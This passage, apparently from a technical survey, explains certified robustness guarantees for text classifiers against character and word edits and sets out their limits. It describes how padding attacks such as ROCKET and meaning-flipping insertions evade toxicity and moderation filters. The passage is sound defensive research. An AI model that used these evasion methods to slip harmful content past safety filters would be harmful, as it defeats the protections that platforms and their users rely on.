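These figures are low for one or two characters, partly because the proof is cautious. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried every single-character edit and found that the news classifier withstood all of them on 62.1% of texts, but the certificate covered only 38.8%. The restriction used in training also lowers accuracy. A classifier of short reviews was 66.6% accurate with it, while a similar one trained without it was 87.2% accurate, but none of the latter's labels could be certified. The classifiers have a single convolutional layer and read one character at a time. Extending the method to BERT or T5 is difficult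 because one changed character can alter several tokens, and because standard transformers have no fixed limit on how much a change in the input can change the output.

The number of edits is also only a rough measure of how much a text's meaning has changed, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. Inserting "not" takes one edit and can turn a threat into a reassurance. If the classifier labeled the threat correctly, a certificate that covers one insertion guarantees that it will give the reassurance the same label, which is now wrong.

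### Certifying a rejection

These text defences all certify that the label stays the same. The same mathematics would also allow them to certify that a detector will reject the text if the label changes, but none of them does.

In the masking example, suppose the attacker replaces four words instead of two. All four are hidden in only 65% of the copies, so the attack can change up to 35% of the votes. "Toxic" may fall from 80% to 45%, so the label can flip and the ordinary certificate fails. But "not toxic" can't get more than 55%. A detector that flagged every text whose winning label had less than 60% of the votes would therefore be certain to catch any such attack that flipped the label, and would still accept the original comment. This guarantee wouldn't cover an ordinary confidence detector, which uses the softmax probability instead of the share of votes. Huang and colleagues derive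 upper and lower limits on vote shares that could be used to certify a detector based on votes, but they use them only to certify labels. For images, *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) certifies a lower limit on the average confidence in the predicted label.

Tramèr's reverse conversion is another way to get a guarantee, and a certificate makes it fast. Suppose a filter accepted a news text only if Abad Rocamora and colleagues' method certified its label for one character edit. The filter would accept and correctly label 38.8% of clean texts, and no attack of up to two character edits on those texts could get a wrong label accepted. Without the option to reject, the share of texts guaranteed against two edits is 13.9%. Since the certificate depends mainly on the top label's lead over the others, this filter would behave much like a confidence detector with a very high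 threshold. It would also reject or mislabel 61.2% of clean texts, which is far too many for most uses.

### Edits without a limit

Each of these guarantees covers a fixed number of edits, but some attacks have no such limit. ROCKET's padding, for example, changes a short tweet by about 1,000 characters. No useful detector could meet a guarantee for that distance, because that many edits can turn a toxic tweet into almost any harmless one. The detector would have to accept the harmless tweet as harmless when someone wrote it sincerely, but also reject it or call it toxic because it could be an edit of the toxic one.

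A guarantee can cover longer additions if it restricts where they go. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) compares two kinds of smoothing for a classifier that takes text and images. When the smoothing corrupted tokens anywhere in the text at a rate of 25%, accuracy fell from 100% to 32.4%. When it corrupted only tokens added at the end, accuracy was 94.9%, because the original request stayed intact. This second method requires knowing where the addition begins, and a comment sent to a moderation filter has no marker between the abuse and the padding.
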